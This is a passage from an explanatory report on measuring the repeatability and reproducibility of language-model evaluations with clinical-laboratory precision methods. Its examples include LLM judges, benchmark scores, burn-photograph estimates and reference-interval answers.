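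This happened because the four solutions had almost the same scores. In a typical group, the smallest gap between two scores was about 0.0000000003, and repeating a measurement typically changed a score by about 20 million times that much. A laboratory would have the same problem if it filled four tubes from one blood sample and ranked them by calcium. Even an excellent assay would rank them differently each time. A precise test has a low ICC in a uniform group for the same reason.

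The problems were too easy to produce real differences between solutions. About 78 per cent of the solutions were correct, and only 16 per cent of the problems had both right and wrong answers among their four solutions. The rankings were most repeatable when the judge had seen half of each solution, with a median correlation of 0.769. The median was zero when the judge had seen only a quarter, probably because the solutions had not yet diverged. It was also zero when the judge had seen the full solutions, because the judge could see the final answers and gave nearly the same score to solutions that were all correct.

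Zhu and Zhang simulated averaging more measurements, with the judge giving up to 500 separate yes-or-no answers at each point, for a total of 748,000 calls. The median correlation rose to only 0.57, and none of the 500 simulated trials met the 0.90 requirement. Averaging reduces the noise but does not widen the gaps between scores. For a probability near one half, bringing the standard error down to the size of the typical smallest gap would take more than a billion billion answers. In 12 of the 32 repeated groups, at least two solutions had exactly the same score, so averaging could not put them in order. The simulation used the judge's measured scores in place of the unknown true ones, so it applies only to this set of problems.

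The second campaign had the judge rank ten solutions at once. At least 24 hours after the first session, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests again, identical to the last byte. Every request got a valid response, and the details that the provider returned with each answer, such as the model's name, did not change. Yet only 78 of the 100 rankings were the same, against a required 99. The result looks quite different on other measures of agreement:

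| What has to match | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The whole ranking of ten | 78 of 100 | 0.78 |
| The solution in first place | 95 of 100 | 0.95 |
| The order of each pair of solutions | 4,436 of 4,500 | 0.986 |

Ten solutions make 45 pairs. If two neighbours swap places, the whole ranking no longer matches, but 44 of the 45 pairs still do. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed by one such swap. The right measure depends on what the ranking is for. If a developer only wants to pick the best answer, 0.95 is the relevant figure. Zhu and Zhang had committed to the strictest measure beforehand and ruled out switching, because the other two would have let them call the judge nearly stable.

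They also tested whether the judge could rank solutions that really differed. For 25 problems, they wrote one correct solution and nine with deliberate errors. The judge ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in 76 to 99 per cent of comparisons, depending on the size of the error. But it did not reliably rank solutions with bigger errors lower, and its success depended more on the kind of error than on the size.

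### Days, providers and server load

At first, Zhu and Zhang called the second failure "overnight drift" because they assumed the provider's system had changed between the two days. To check, they sent the 100 requests in ten sessions, five on each of two days. The median share of identical rankings was 0.805 for two sessions on the same day and 0.800 for sessions on different days. A second round over five days gave 0.815 and 0.810, although sessions on the least stable day agreed at only 0.780. In laboratory terms, this judge's intermediate precision over several days was about the same as its repeatability.

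In Suzuki's study, labels changed no more between days than within a day for 13 of the 14 deployments. But gemini-3.8-flash, which he reached by two routes, changed its label for one or two prompts between the two days, even though it gave each prompt the same label all five times within each day. A test on a single day would have shown its labels to be perfectly repeatable.

The service used to access a model can matter too. At temperature 0, claude-haiku-4-5 changed its output for 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service, but for only two through the cloud service Amazon Bedrock. A record that gives only the model's name would not show this difference.

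Zhu and Zhang also sent their 100 requests to four providers' endpoints, in five sessions on each of two days. All four fell well short of the required 0.99:

| Provider | Median same-day agreement | "Fingerprint" returned with each answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.88 | Always the same |
| OpenAI | 0.85 | 19 different values in one day |
| Qwen | 0.78 | None |
| Mistral | 0.74 | None |

Some providers return a fingerprint, a code that is supposed to identify the system behind an answer, but it was of little help here. OpenAI's answers agreed no more often when their fingerprints matched than when they differed, and DeepSeek's rankings varied even though its fingerprint stayed the same. Zhu and Zhang conclude that a model name on a shared endpoint does not identify a fixed system.

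Running a model on one's own server gives more control but does not guarantee identical answers. Zhu and Zhang sent the same requests to a model on a server with vLLM's batch-invariant mode switched on. Excluding malformed answers, 1.28 per cent of the rankings disagreed between sessions when the server was otherwise idle, and 10.75 per cent disagreed when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. The second figure was close to the level of the commercial endpoints. In Suzuki's test, by contrast, eight simultaneous senders made no difference. He used a much later version of vLLM and a different model and GPU, and Qin and colleagues' results suggest that such details matter. Testers who switch the mode on therefore also have to check that it works under a realistic load.

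Heavy load was enough to cause this much disagreement on Zhu and Zhang's server, but they do not claim that it is the cause on commercial endpoints, which they could not inspect. They acknowledge that their choice of problems created the near-ties, and that rankings might not collapse like this when a judge compares clearly different answers. They analysed the near-ties using only one judge model, one endpoint, one kind of arithmetic problem and one prompt template. They do not conclude that language models are unusable as judges, but they say that a pilot with about 2 per cent of the calls would have shown that neither of their requirements could be met.

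### Making a whole pipeline repeatable

In most applications the model is one of several steps, and each of the others can add variation. Suzuki built a system that checks whether the documents for a medical device meet a given requirement. One requirement, from US Food and Drug Administration guidance on blood glucose meters, is that a study include at least two meters and take at least ten measurements with each at every glucose level. He had the commercial model claude-opus-5-5 check this requirement five times in one day and got "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

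His own system works in stages:

1. It extracts the text of each document, using character recognition for scanned pages.
2. It cuts the text into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It finds the six passages that best match the requirement.
4. It gives them to the model Gemma 4 31B, which writes a label, a reason and supporting quotations.
5. It deletes any quotation that does not appear in the source.

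At every stage, the software also records a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the data changes. Suzuki could compare the hashes from two runs to find the first stage where the runs differed.

He ran the system on 337 documents about glucose meters, which produced 776 assessments. He then repeated the process, interrupting and resuming it, changing the order of the documents, processing more of them at once, moving to another machine with the same model of GPU, and coming back on another day. Every hash matched every time. Four runs on a second set of documents, about infusion pumps, also agreed completely. Of the 20 questions he asked about more than one device, 19 received different labels for different devices, so the system was not simply giving the same answer to everything.

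Suzuki then removed the safeguards from one stage at a time. Without batch invariance in the character recognition, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 scanned documents. Without batch invariance in the second stage, the lists of numbers changed for nearly every document. A team that makes only the final model repeatable may still get varying results, because the model receives different text each time.

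The exact match also depended on the hardware and settings. On a different type of GPU, the H100, 34 of the 776 labels changed. A second H100 machine reproduced the first one's results exactly, so the type of GPU caused the changes, not random variation. Another setting limits how much prompt text the server processes in one step. When Suzuki lowered this limit by about three quarters, nothing changed if the server handled one assessment at a time. When it handled eight at a time, the model's output changed for 122 assessments in one run and 114 in another. Qin and colleagues found the same sensitivity to divided prompts.

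If a system gives identical output under the same conditions, a company can change a document or a prompt, run the system again, and know that the change caused every difference it sees. If the output varies anyway, the company would need many runs to tell the effect of the change from ordinary variation.

Identical output does not show that an assessment is correct. Suzuki reduced the scatter to zero under fixed conditions but did not measure bias. He did not check how often the labels were right or whether experts would find the quotations useful. A fixed configuration can also hide how close a decision was. Of the 650 assessments in which the model received exactly the same prompt on both types of GPU, 30 received different labels. Those 30 were presumably close calls, but on either machine alone they would have looked completely stable. Suzuki suggests deliberately changing the configuration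 to reveal such uncertainty. His employer sells the system, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the results.

### When repeats are only copies

Testers can also measure too little variation, as Anand nearly did when a gateway answered repeated requests with saved copies of earlier responses. Anand warns that any study of judges' reliability through such a gateway would find them perfectly consistent. Sending more requests would make this false conclusion more convincing, because the scores would still be identical.

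Saving whole answers is different from *prompt caching*, in which the server keeps its intermediate calculations for a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. The model still writes a new answer each time, so each run is a genuine repeat, but the caching may affect the result. In Suzuki's data, the variation in outputs was related to prompt caching on Google's Gemini service but not on OpenAI's.

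Identical answers can mean either that the system is repeatable or that it is returning saved copies. To tell which, testers can compare the responses' identifiers, as Anand did, or ask for a long answer several times at a high temperature, with a different seed each time. If the answers are still identical, the system is probably returning saved copies.

A study can also lose variation that its design was meant to include. Some of Anand's judges write out their reasoning before answering, and that text counts towards the limit on an answer's length. When the limit left room only for a score, these judges returned empty answers without an error message, so they dropped out of the panel even though the study's design still listed them. Readers of published work often cannot check for such problems. In Anand's survey of papers that compare systems using a judge, only about one in five reported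 whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

### What to fix and what to record

How much a tester can hold fixed depends on access to the model. Zhu and Zhang distinguish three levels. If testers know only the model's name, their results describe how the endpoint behaved during that session. If the provider lets them choose a dated version, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same, but the software and hardware running it can still change. Testers can hold all of these fixed only on their own server, and even then they have to confirm that the answers repeat under load.

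Testers should also check that an endpoint applies its settings. Zhu and Zhang found four cases where a service did not behave as its documentation described. In one, the service exceeded a limit on answer length 39-fold. Another provider rejected requests at temperature 0. Eight of Suzuki's 14 deployments also rejected them, and four more accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it.

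The following checklist combines the conditions that mattered in these studies. Testers can't control the server behind a commercial endpoint, but they can record what the provider reports about it and repeat the same requests on several days.

| Condition | What to fix | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A dated version, or a copy of the weights | The model name in every response, any fingerprint, and a hash of the weights if available |
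| Route | One provider, service and region | All three, and any gateway in between |
| Request | Every byte, including hidden instructions and the order of items | The full request and its hash |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, length limit and amount of reasoning | The values sent, and whether tests showed that the endpoint obeyed them |
| Server, if the tester runs it | GPU model, software versions, batch invariance and how the server divides prompts | The same details, the driver version and the number of simultaneous requests |
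| Earlier answers | Saved answers and memory switched off, with a new session for each repeat | The identifier of each response, and any report of prompt caching |
| Time | Repeats close together for repeatability, and on separate days for intermediate precision | The start and end time of every request |
| Other steps | Text extraction, search and the rules for reading the answer | A hash of each step's output |
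| Failures | A rule, set before testing, for empty or malformed answers | The raw response, error codes, retries and the reason each answer ended |

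## Measuring how much repeated runs differ

After fixing the conditions they can, testers still have to measure the variation that remains. Chesher warns that repeating an assay twenty times in a row and calculating the standard deviation tends to underestimate this variation, because conditions during a single session may not reflect the laboratory's usual ones. Laboratories therefore spread their readings over several weeks, in a layout that lets them work out how much of the variation comes from each source.

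### The twenty-day study

In the 2014 edition of EP05, CLSI describes a standard experiment for one laboratory. Staff measure the same sample on 20 days, in two runs a day, with two readings in each run, for a total of 80. A run is a batch of samples that the analyser measures together. Chesher, describing the previous edition, gives the practical rules. Staff leave at least two hours between runs and change the order of the samples. Each run includes a quality control sample, to check that the analyser is working properly, and at least ten patients' samples, to imitate normal work. Staff test at least two concentrations, because an assay can be more precise at one than at another.

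Each reading belongs to one run and each run to one day, so statisticians call the design nested. They treat a reading as a sum of four parts:

reading = general average + shift for that day + shift for that run + error of that reading.

CLSI's guideline includes a worked example with glucose, and R Documentation's *Inermediate Precision Data from CLSI EP05-A3* provides the 80 readings for the statistical software R. The readings average about 244 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The calculation starts with a *mean square* for each level of the design. The error mean square is the variance of the readings around the average of their own run. The run mean square is the variance of the run averages within a day, multiplied by two because each average contains two readings. The day mean square is the variance of the 20 daily averages, multiplied by four because each contains four readings.

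Daily averages would differ a little even if the days had no effect, because each average carries some of the scatter of its runs and readings. The expected mean squares show how much:

- error: σ²_error
- run: σ²_error + 2σ²_run
- day: σ²_error + 2σ²_run + 4σ²_day

Subtracting each line from the one below it isolates one source at a time.

| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance | Standard deviation (mg/dL) |
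|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 21.9 | (21.9 − 14.1) ÷ 4 | 1.95 | 1.4 |
| Run | 14.1 | (14.1 − 7.9) ÷ 2 | 3.10 | 1.8 |
| Error | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.90 | 2.8 |
| Within-laboratory total | | 1.95 + 3.10 + 7.90 | 12.95 | 3.6 |

The variances can be added together, unlike the standard deviations. The within-laboratory standard deviation of 3.6 mg/dL gives a coefficient of variation of 1.5 per cent. Software may give slightly different figures because, according to R Documentation, CLSI rounded its intermediate results.

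Twenty readings in a single run would have shown only the standard deviation of 2.8 and missed nearly two fifths of the variance. If the laboratory reported the average of two readings from the same run, the error variance would halve to 3.95 and the total variance would fall to 9.0, for a standard deviation of 3.0. Averaging does not remove shifts between days or runs, because they affect both readings. If all the variation had come from individual readings, the standard deviation would have fallen to 2.5.

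In December 2025, CLSI replaced the 2014 edition with a shorter one, cut from 120 pages to 96. CLSI says the new edition still has standardised procedures for single-site and multi-site studies, and an appendix of more advanced methods. Its public summary does not list what changed or give the number of days and runs, so a laboratory planning a study now will need the new text for the layout. The arithmetic above holds for any nested design with two runs a day and two readings a run.

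### Choosing the "day" and the "run"

To use this design on a benchmark, evaluators have to decide what corresponds to each level. The word "run" is confusing because a laboratory run contains several readings, while one run of a model through a benchmark produces a single score, which corresponds to one reading. "Session" is a clearer name for the middle level.

| Glucose study | Benchmark study | Variation that the level can capture |
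|---|---|---|
| Day | Calendar day | Changes in the provider's software or in typical demand |
| Run | Session, such as morning or evening | Server load at that time |
| Reading | One run through all the items | Random draws of tokens and small rounding differences |

With 500 items, the full design would take 80 runs and 40,000 requests. A five-day study with two sessions a day and two runs a session would take 10,000 requests.

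The levels should be conditions that will vary when people use the model. On a commercial endpoint, the day is a sensible choice, although it may not matter. For example, repeated results from Zhu and Zhang's judge agreed about as well across different days as within the same day. The day mean square may then by chance be smaller than the session mean square, so the subtraction gives a negative variance, which statisticians usually report as zero. On a tester's own server with fixed software, little changes from day to day, and the type of GPU might be a more useful top level.

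CLSI assumes that the measuring process is stable throughout the study, and that the variation from each source is random, independent and normally distributed. A single answer marked right or wrong isn't normally distributed, but a score over 500 items usually comes close. Stability is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose a provider replaces a model halfway through a 20-day study, and the daily average is steady at 70 per cent before the change and 73 per cent after it. The calculation would give a day-to-day standard deviation of about 1.5 points, even though the score changed only once. Plotting the daily averages in order would show the change.

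Evaluators should also treat outliers differently from laboratories. Chesher describes a rule that if two readings differ by more than 5.5 times the standard deviation found in a preliminary test, staff reject the pair, find and fix the cause, and repeat the run. If the preliminary standard deviation for glucose were 2.8 mg/dL, the rule would apply to differences above about 15 mg/dL. In an assay, such a difference often has a cause that staff can correct, such as an air bubble. But a wildly different answer from a language model may be part of its normal behaviour, which users will also encounter. Evaluators should therefore discard a result only if something outside the system under test caused it, such as a lost connection on their side, and should set this rule before testing.

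### A benchmark of 500 items

A hypothetical benchmark of 500 items shows how much of a score's uncertainty repeated runs can reveal. A model gets 300 items right every time, 100 wrong every time, and each of the other 100 right half the time. Its average score is 350, or 70 per cent.

Only the last 100 items vary from run to run. Each is like a coin toss, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The number of right answers therefore has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. The repeatability of the score is this standard deviation divided by the 500 items, or 1.0 percentage point.

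The choice of items adds further uncertainty if the evaluator wants to know how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. For one answer to a randomly chosen item, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In Wang's terms, the prediction variance is 0.05, because a fifth of the items have a variance of 0.25 and the rest have none. The other 0.16 is data variance, from differences in difficulty. With K runs, the standard error of the average score is

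√((0.16 + 0.05 ÷ K) ÷ 500).

| Runs | Standard error for these 500 items | Standard error including the choice of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 points | 2.05 points |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.79 |

A developer who wants to know whether another run would give a similar score needs the 1.0 figure. A hospital that has seen one run and wants to know how the model would do on questions outside the benchmark needs the 2.05 figure, which unlimited repeat runs would lower only to 1.79. None of these figures gives the chance that a user who asks a single question will get a right answer, which might be 100 per cent, 50 per cent or zero, depending on the question.

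Adding new items would help the hospital much more than repeating the existing ones. Four runs of the 500 items take 2,000 requests and give a standard error of 1.86 points. One run of 2,000 items takes the same number of requests and gives a standard error of 1.02 points. But writing 1,500 good new questions usually costs much more than sending 1,500 more requests, which partly explains why evaluators repeat the questions they have.

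A single run cannot show how repeatable the score is. A second model might always get the same 350 of the 500 items right, while a third might have a 70 per cent chance on every item. All three models average 70 per cent, and all three have a standard error of 2.05 points when the calculation includes variation from the choice of items. But their run-to-run standard deviations are 1.0, zero and 2.05 points. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage, √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), therefore gives the correct run-to-run variation only for the third model.

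### How far apart two results can be

The repeatability standard deviation also gives a limit on how far two results are likely to differ by chance. If each result has a standard deviation s, their difference has a variance of s² + s² and so a standard deviation of √2 × s. About 95 per cent of normally distributed values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of their average, so the limit is

1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s.

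ISO calls this the repeatability limit when both results come from repeatability conditions. For the 500-item benchmark, it is 2.8 points. Chance alone could explain a rise from 70 per cent one day to 72 the next, but a rise to 74 would give the evaluator reason to suspect that something changed. Averaging four runs on each occasion would halve the limit to 1.4 points if the occasion itself adds no variation. Otherwise, as with the two glucose readings, part of the difference would not average out.

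The multiplier of 2.77 assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviation, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate it, and the estimate may be poor. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the standard deviation is about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five runs, and about 0.8 to 1.5 times with 20. To allow for this, statisticians replace 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution. *Prediction interval*, an article on monitoring patients and laboratory systems, uses 2.26 when the standard deviation comes from ten results. The limit for the benchmark would then be 3.2 points.

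Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, applied such an interval to benchmark scores. They gave six models of that time two sets of questions about compass directions, one with 100 questions and one with 5,760, and repeated most of the tests 30 times. If the first n runs have an average x̄ and a standard deviation s, the average of n′ future runs should fall within

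x̄ ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′).

With temperature 0 and a fixed seed, Blackwell and colleagues rarely needed more than three repeats to get an interval no wider than one percentage point. With default settings, two models still had wider intervals on the 100 questions after 30 repeats. The model in the 500-item example would need about 34 runs, so three repeats is not a safe general rule.

They suggest adding runs until the interval is narrow enough, which can end a study too early. Two runs of the 500-item benchmark have about a 6 per cent chance of giving exactly the same score. The estimated standard deviation and the width of the interval would then both be zero, even though the model still varies. Setting a minimum number of runs in advance avoids this. The interval also covers only future runs on the same items, so it omits the uncertainty from the choice of items.

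Laboratories use the same reasoning when a doctor compares two results from one patient. The patient's body now adds its own variation to the analyser's, so the limit, called the *reference change value* (RCV), combines the two coefficients of variation:

RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV²_analytical + CV²_within-subject).

With 3 per cent analytical and 6 per cent within-subject variation, this gives 2.77 × √(9 + 36), or 18.6 per cent. A smaller change could be ordinary fluctuation. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* lists real values of 3.35 per cent for sodium, 16.7 per cent for glucose and 103 per cent for direct bilirubin. The sodium value is so small because the body keeps sodium within a narrow range.

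*Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* points out that the formula assumes everyone has the same within-subject variation. It also describes a logarithmic version, now recommended, which accounts for percentage rises and falls not being symmetrical. A rise from 100 to 120 is 20 per cent, but the fall back to 100 is 17 per cent. In the example, the logarithmic limits are a rise of about 20.4 per cent and a fall of about 17.0 per cent.

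The same method applies to the discharge summaries, where single scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on a five-point scale. The judge's variation had a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the summarising model's 0.4. The scores of two summaries of the same notes would have to differ by more than 2.77 × 0.5, or about 1.4 points, to suggest that the model had changed. An evaluator who had measured only the judge's variation would set the limit at 0.8 points and often conclude that the model had changed when it had not.

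The standard deviation must also be measured under conditions that match the comparison. *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring* estimates the analyser's variation from routine quality control instead of a short experiment, to reflect everyday operating conditions. Similarly, an evaluator who compares benchmark scores from March and June needs a standard deviation that includes variation between days.

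### Five answers to each burn photograph

In *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) applied several of these measures to three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, in July 2026. They gave each model 153 photographs of burns and repeated each photograph five times, with the same prompt and in a new conversation each time. They asked the models to estimate what percentage of the photograph showed burned skin and what percentage of the patient's body surface that burn covered, and to classify the patient's skin tone as light or dark.

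For the first question, the researchers had a firm reference value, because earlier researchers had marked the burned area in every photograph, with advice from a burn expert, and software could count the pixels. The results, in percentage points unless marked otherwise, were:

| Burned share of the photograph | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median range of the five answers | 25 | 19 | 5 |
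| Largest range for any photograph | 65 | 64 | 25 |
| ICC | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Mean coefficient of variation | 29.6% | 35.9% | 13.4% |
| Bias | +16.8 | +4.5 | +2.2 |
| Mean absolute error of one answer | 18.8 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| Mean absolute error of a five-answer average | 17.8 | 10.1 | 7.7 |

Güler and colleagues accepted an answer if it was within 10 points of the reference, a band 20 points wide. Gemini's five answers to a typical photograph spanned about 25 points, which is wider than that band. The range of five normally distributed readings is usually about 2.3 standard deviations, so a range of 25 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. By the 2.77 rule, two of Gemini's answers to the same photograph could differ by about 30 points through chance alone.

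Fable 5 was the most repeatable on every measure, but the order of Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the statistic. Gemini had the wider range, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the worse ICC and coefficient of variation. Gemini's bias probably explains part of this, because its answers were much too high on average, and dividing the same scatter by a higher average gives a lower coefficient of variation. GPT-5.6 Sol also distinguished less between small and large burns, which lowers the ICC.

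The contrast was greater for body surface. GPT-5.6 Sol had an ICC of 0.88, which suggests good reliability, but a coefficient of variation of 43.1 per cent, which suggests very poor reliability. Its median range was 1.3 percentage points. Half of the burns covered no more than 2.5 per cent of the body, so even small differences between answers were large in relative terms. A few much larger burns kept the ICC high.

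Whether a range of 1.3 points matters depends on what the estimate is for. Doctors use the Parkland formula to plan the first 24 hours of fluids after a serious burn. Under this formula, an adult weighing 80 kilograms receives 320 millilitres for each percentage point of body surface burned. If the formula applied to such a patient, a range of 1.3 points would mean a difference of about 0.4 litres, and Gemini's median range of 2.6 points would mean about 0.8 litres. These figures are only conversions, since no patient in the study received treatment based on a model's answer.

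#### Random and systematic error

Asking a model five times and averaging its answers improved accuracy surprisingly little. The mean absolute error fell by 0.95 points for Gemini, 2.22 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.24 for Fable 5. The squared error, which is the sum of a random and a systematic part, fell by 19.9, 38.0 and 7.1 per cent respectively. Averaging five independent answers removes four fifths of the random part, so dividing these reductions by 0.8 shows that random error made up about 25, 48 and 9 per cent of the squared error. The rest was systematic error, which no number of repeats could remove.

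For the same reason, a reliability figure can improve much more than accuracy does. GPT-5.6 Sol's single answers had an ICC of 0.57. The standard formula for averages puts the ICC of its five-answer average at about 0.87, which many researchers would call good. The average answer was still about 10 points off.

Much of the systematic error followed a pattern. Güler and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's average answers, and all three lines were too flat. For GPT-5.6 Sol the line was

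estimate = 13.8 + 0.58 × true percentage.

A burn that filled 10 per cent of the photograph would get an estimate of about 20 per cent, and one that filled 60 per cent would get about 49. The paper describes all three models as overestimating small burns and underestimating large ones, but this does not quite fit Gemini. Its average answer was too high for 148 of the 153 photographs. Its line, with an intercept of 22.2 and a slope of 0.76, stays above the true value for burns of up to about 92 per cent, and the largest burn in the set filled only 83 per cent.

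Laboratories correct a steady bias by calibration. Güler and colleagues tried a simple version, multiplying all of a model's averaged answers by one constant: 0.53 for Gemini, 0.78 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.85 for Fable 5. The mean absolute errors fell to 8.3, 8.7 and 7.3 points, and most of the apparent difference in accuracy between the models disappeared. The errors were nearly the same when the researchers calculated each constant without the photograph it was used to correct. They conclude that calibration corrects errors that repetition can't. This is clearest for Gemini, whose error more than halved. Repetition contributed more for GPT-5.6 Sol, where averaging had reduced the error by 2.2 points and the constant reduced it by a further 1.4. Nobody yet knows whether the constants would work for other photographs or later versions of the models.

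The random error also grew with the size of the estimate. Güler and colleagues compared the standard deviation of each photograph's five answers with the model's average estimate, and found rank correlations of 0.44 for Gemini, 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.41 for Fable 5. A single standard deviation for the whole set would overstate the random error for small burns and understate it for large ones, where a mistake in the fluid calculation involves the most fluid. Laboratories test assays at more than one concentration because they have the same problem. An evaluator could likewise report the random error separately for small, medium and large burns.

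All three models made larger errors on photographs of dark skin, but those photographs also showed larger burns, covering a median of 6 per cent of the body against 2 per cent. After adjusting for burn size, the researchers could no longer demonstrate a difference in the estimates of burn extent, but with only 29 photographs of dark skin, they could not rule one out. The skin-tone labels also changed between repeats, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.60 and 0.86.

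In laboratory terms, the study measured something close to repeatability. It did not separate days or sessions, and it used one prompt. The models ran in their ordinary web interfaces, where the researchers could not set the temperature and the provider could change the version without notice. This is how most people use the models, but it leaves the causes of the variation unknown. The reference for body surface was less certain than the pixel count, because two physicians agreed on each value together and the study did not measure how much their separate estimates would have differed.

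### Reference intervals from older models

Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, used a layout much closer to the nested design, on a far larger scale but with older models. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the lower and upper limits of the reference interval, the range of results that a laboratory expects in healthy people, for many laboratory tests in a 30-year-old man or woman of a given height and weight. They sent each prompt 100 times per session, in two sessions a day for five days, a total of 726,000 requests.

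Across the tests in the study, the median coefficient of variation was 26.5 per cent for the lower limit and 15.8 per cent for the upper. The newer models were more consistent. At the upper limit, GPT-3.5 Turbo's median was more than twice GPT-4's and nearly four times GPT-4o's. These figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the study shows how decisions about the data can change a precision estimate.

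Meyer and colleagues analysed only 246,842 of the answers, about a third. They left out any test for which fewer than 80 per cent of the answers gave the unit in the same way, which removed 75 tests. Some of the differences were trivial, such as "liter" and "litre", but others were errors, such as "pictogram" for "picogram". They also dropped answers in the wrong format and answers whose lower limit was above the upper one. The exclusions made it possible to calculate a coefficient of variation, which would be meaningless across mixed units. But inconsistent units are a failure of repeatability, and the researchers acknowledge that leaving them out may have made the models look more consistent than they were. A fuller report would give both how often the model returned a usable answer and how much the usable answers varied.

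The coefficient of variation also exaggerates differences near zero, which may be one reason the lower limits looked less stable. If half of a model's answers give an interval of 0 to 10 and half give 1 to 11, both limits differ by one unit, but the coefficient of variation is 100 per cent for the lower limit and about 5 per cent for the upper.

Some of the variation may not have been model error, because laboratories use different reference intervals when their methods differ, and the prompt did not name a method. The answers varied most for tests that laboratories have not standardised. At the lower limit, the coefficients of variation for these tests were about three times as high as for well-standardised tests. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the models had less good training data on these tests. The question may also have had several correct answers, with the models alternating between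 them.

Running two sessions on each of five days would have allowed a breakdown like the one for glucose. But in their main results, Meyer and colleagues give only coefficients of variation for the answers as a whole, without separate figures for days and sessions, so a reader can't tell whether the models changed during the week or varied just as much within a single session.

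## Measuring agreement across prompts, judges and sites

The burn study used one team and one prompt, so it can't show how much the results would change with a different team or wording. Interlaboratory studies test whether different laboratories get the same result. An organiser divides one material into identical portions and sends them to several laboratories, which measure them repeatedly by the same written method. The scatter within each laboratory gives the repeatability. The differences between the laboratories' averages, corrected for that scatter, give the between-laboratory part of the reproducibility variance.

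Model answers are easier to share than blood samples, which must be the same in every tube and not degrade in transit. A file of 200 answers can be copied exactly, so any number of teams can score the same specimens. This advantage disappears if the specimen is a model behind a commercial endpoint. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* used eight endpoints, and providers withdrew four of them within ten weeks of the measurements, so nobody can repeat the study as designed.

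### Every operator measures every part

Factories check their measuring instruments with a similar experiment, the gauge study. In a common version, two operators each measure the same ten parts twice, giving 40 readings. Statisticians call this design crossed because every operator measures every part, whereas each run in the glucose study belonged to only one day. This design lets them separate four sources of variation: the parts, the operators, the scatter between repeat readings, and the interaction between part and operator, which arises when operators disagree more about some parts than others.

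The interaction between judge and model matters most when an evaluator compares models. Suppose one judge gives two summarising models 4.0 and 3.6 points out of 5, and a second judge gives them 3.5 and 3.1. The second judge is half a point harsher but finds the same difference between the models, so general harshness cancels out when the same judges score both. If a third judge gives them 3.5 and 3.8, that judge prefers the second model, and this difference in preference does not cancel out.

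Prompt wordings, judges, providers and evaluation teams can all fill the role of the operator in a laboratory reliability study. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested prompt wording in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, by having 15 models summarise European Union legal documents with three prompts. Some models moved by as many as seven places in the overall ranking, but the large moves were among mid-ranked models with nearly equal scores, and the top and bottom groups stayed the same. A typical model's score changed by only 0.034, compared with a gap of 0.242 between the best and worst models.

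The provider seems to matter less when judges compare systems. Anand included one judge model twice, through two services. The choice of service produced at most 5 per cent as much disagreement about the systems as the choice among current judge models. Suzuki found that repeatability, which is a separate matter, could differ considerably between two routes to the same model.

Teams can reach different results even when they use the same data. *CARE-MH* (2026) reran published benchmarks for mental-health models. The results for CounselBench were similar to the published ones, but those for MentalBench were not, probably because the models available under the same names had changed. The choice of analysis can also change results. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, two equally defensible rules for merging repeated runs gave different results for four of the eight models and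 changed the overall figure by 7 percentage points.

### Chosen judges are not a random sample

A gauge study with two operators can show how much those two differ. Its results apply to operators in general only if the two were chosen at random, and even then only roughly. Evaluators seldom pick judges at random. They use well-known models they have access to, and nobody has a list of all possible judges to draw from.

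Statisticians call a set of judges *random* if it represents a larger population, and *fixed* if the conclusions concern only those judges. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats judges as fixed because evaluators usually choose them deliberately. The choice between random and fixed affects the reliability figure. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated ratings of language learners' messages by three models with four prompts. The reliability of the average rating was 0.93 if the three models represented capable models in general, and 0.98 if the conclusions concerned only those three.

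The simulation also shows that three judges reveal little about a population. Kishore estimated the variance in severity between models at 0.077, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends using six to ten prompt wordings, which are easy to add, and making narrower claims about models, because models are harder to add.

Evaluators must also decide which prompts count as versions of the same instrument. Kishore treats two wordings as interchangeable only if they keep the same rubric and scale, and treats a prompt that adds a criterion as a different instrument. By that standard, the three German prompts were not interchangeable, because one specified four sections modelled on the reference summaries. The study therefore measured the effect of changing the task as well as the wording.

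A single questionable prompt can account for most of the variance in a model's score. When Messing tested models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU with four wordings of the prompt, the choice of wording accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many answers that ran too long. Messing excluded this wording, but including it and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the share to 70 per cent.

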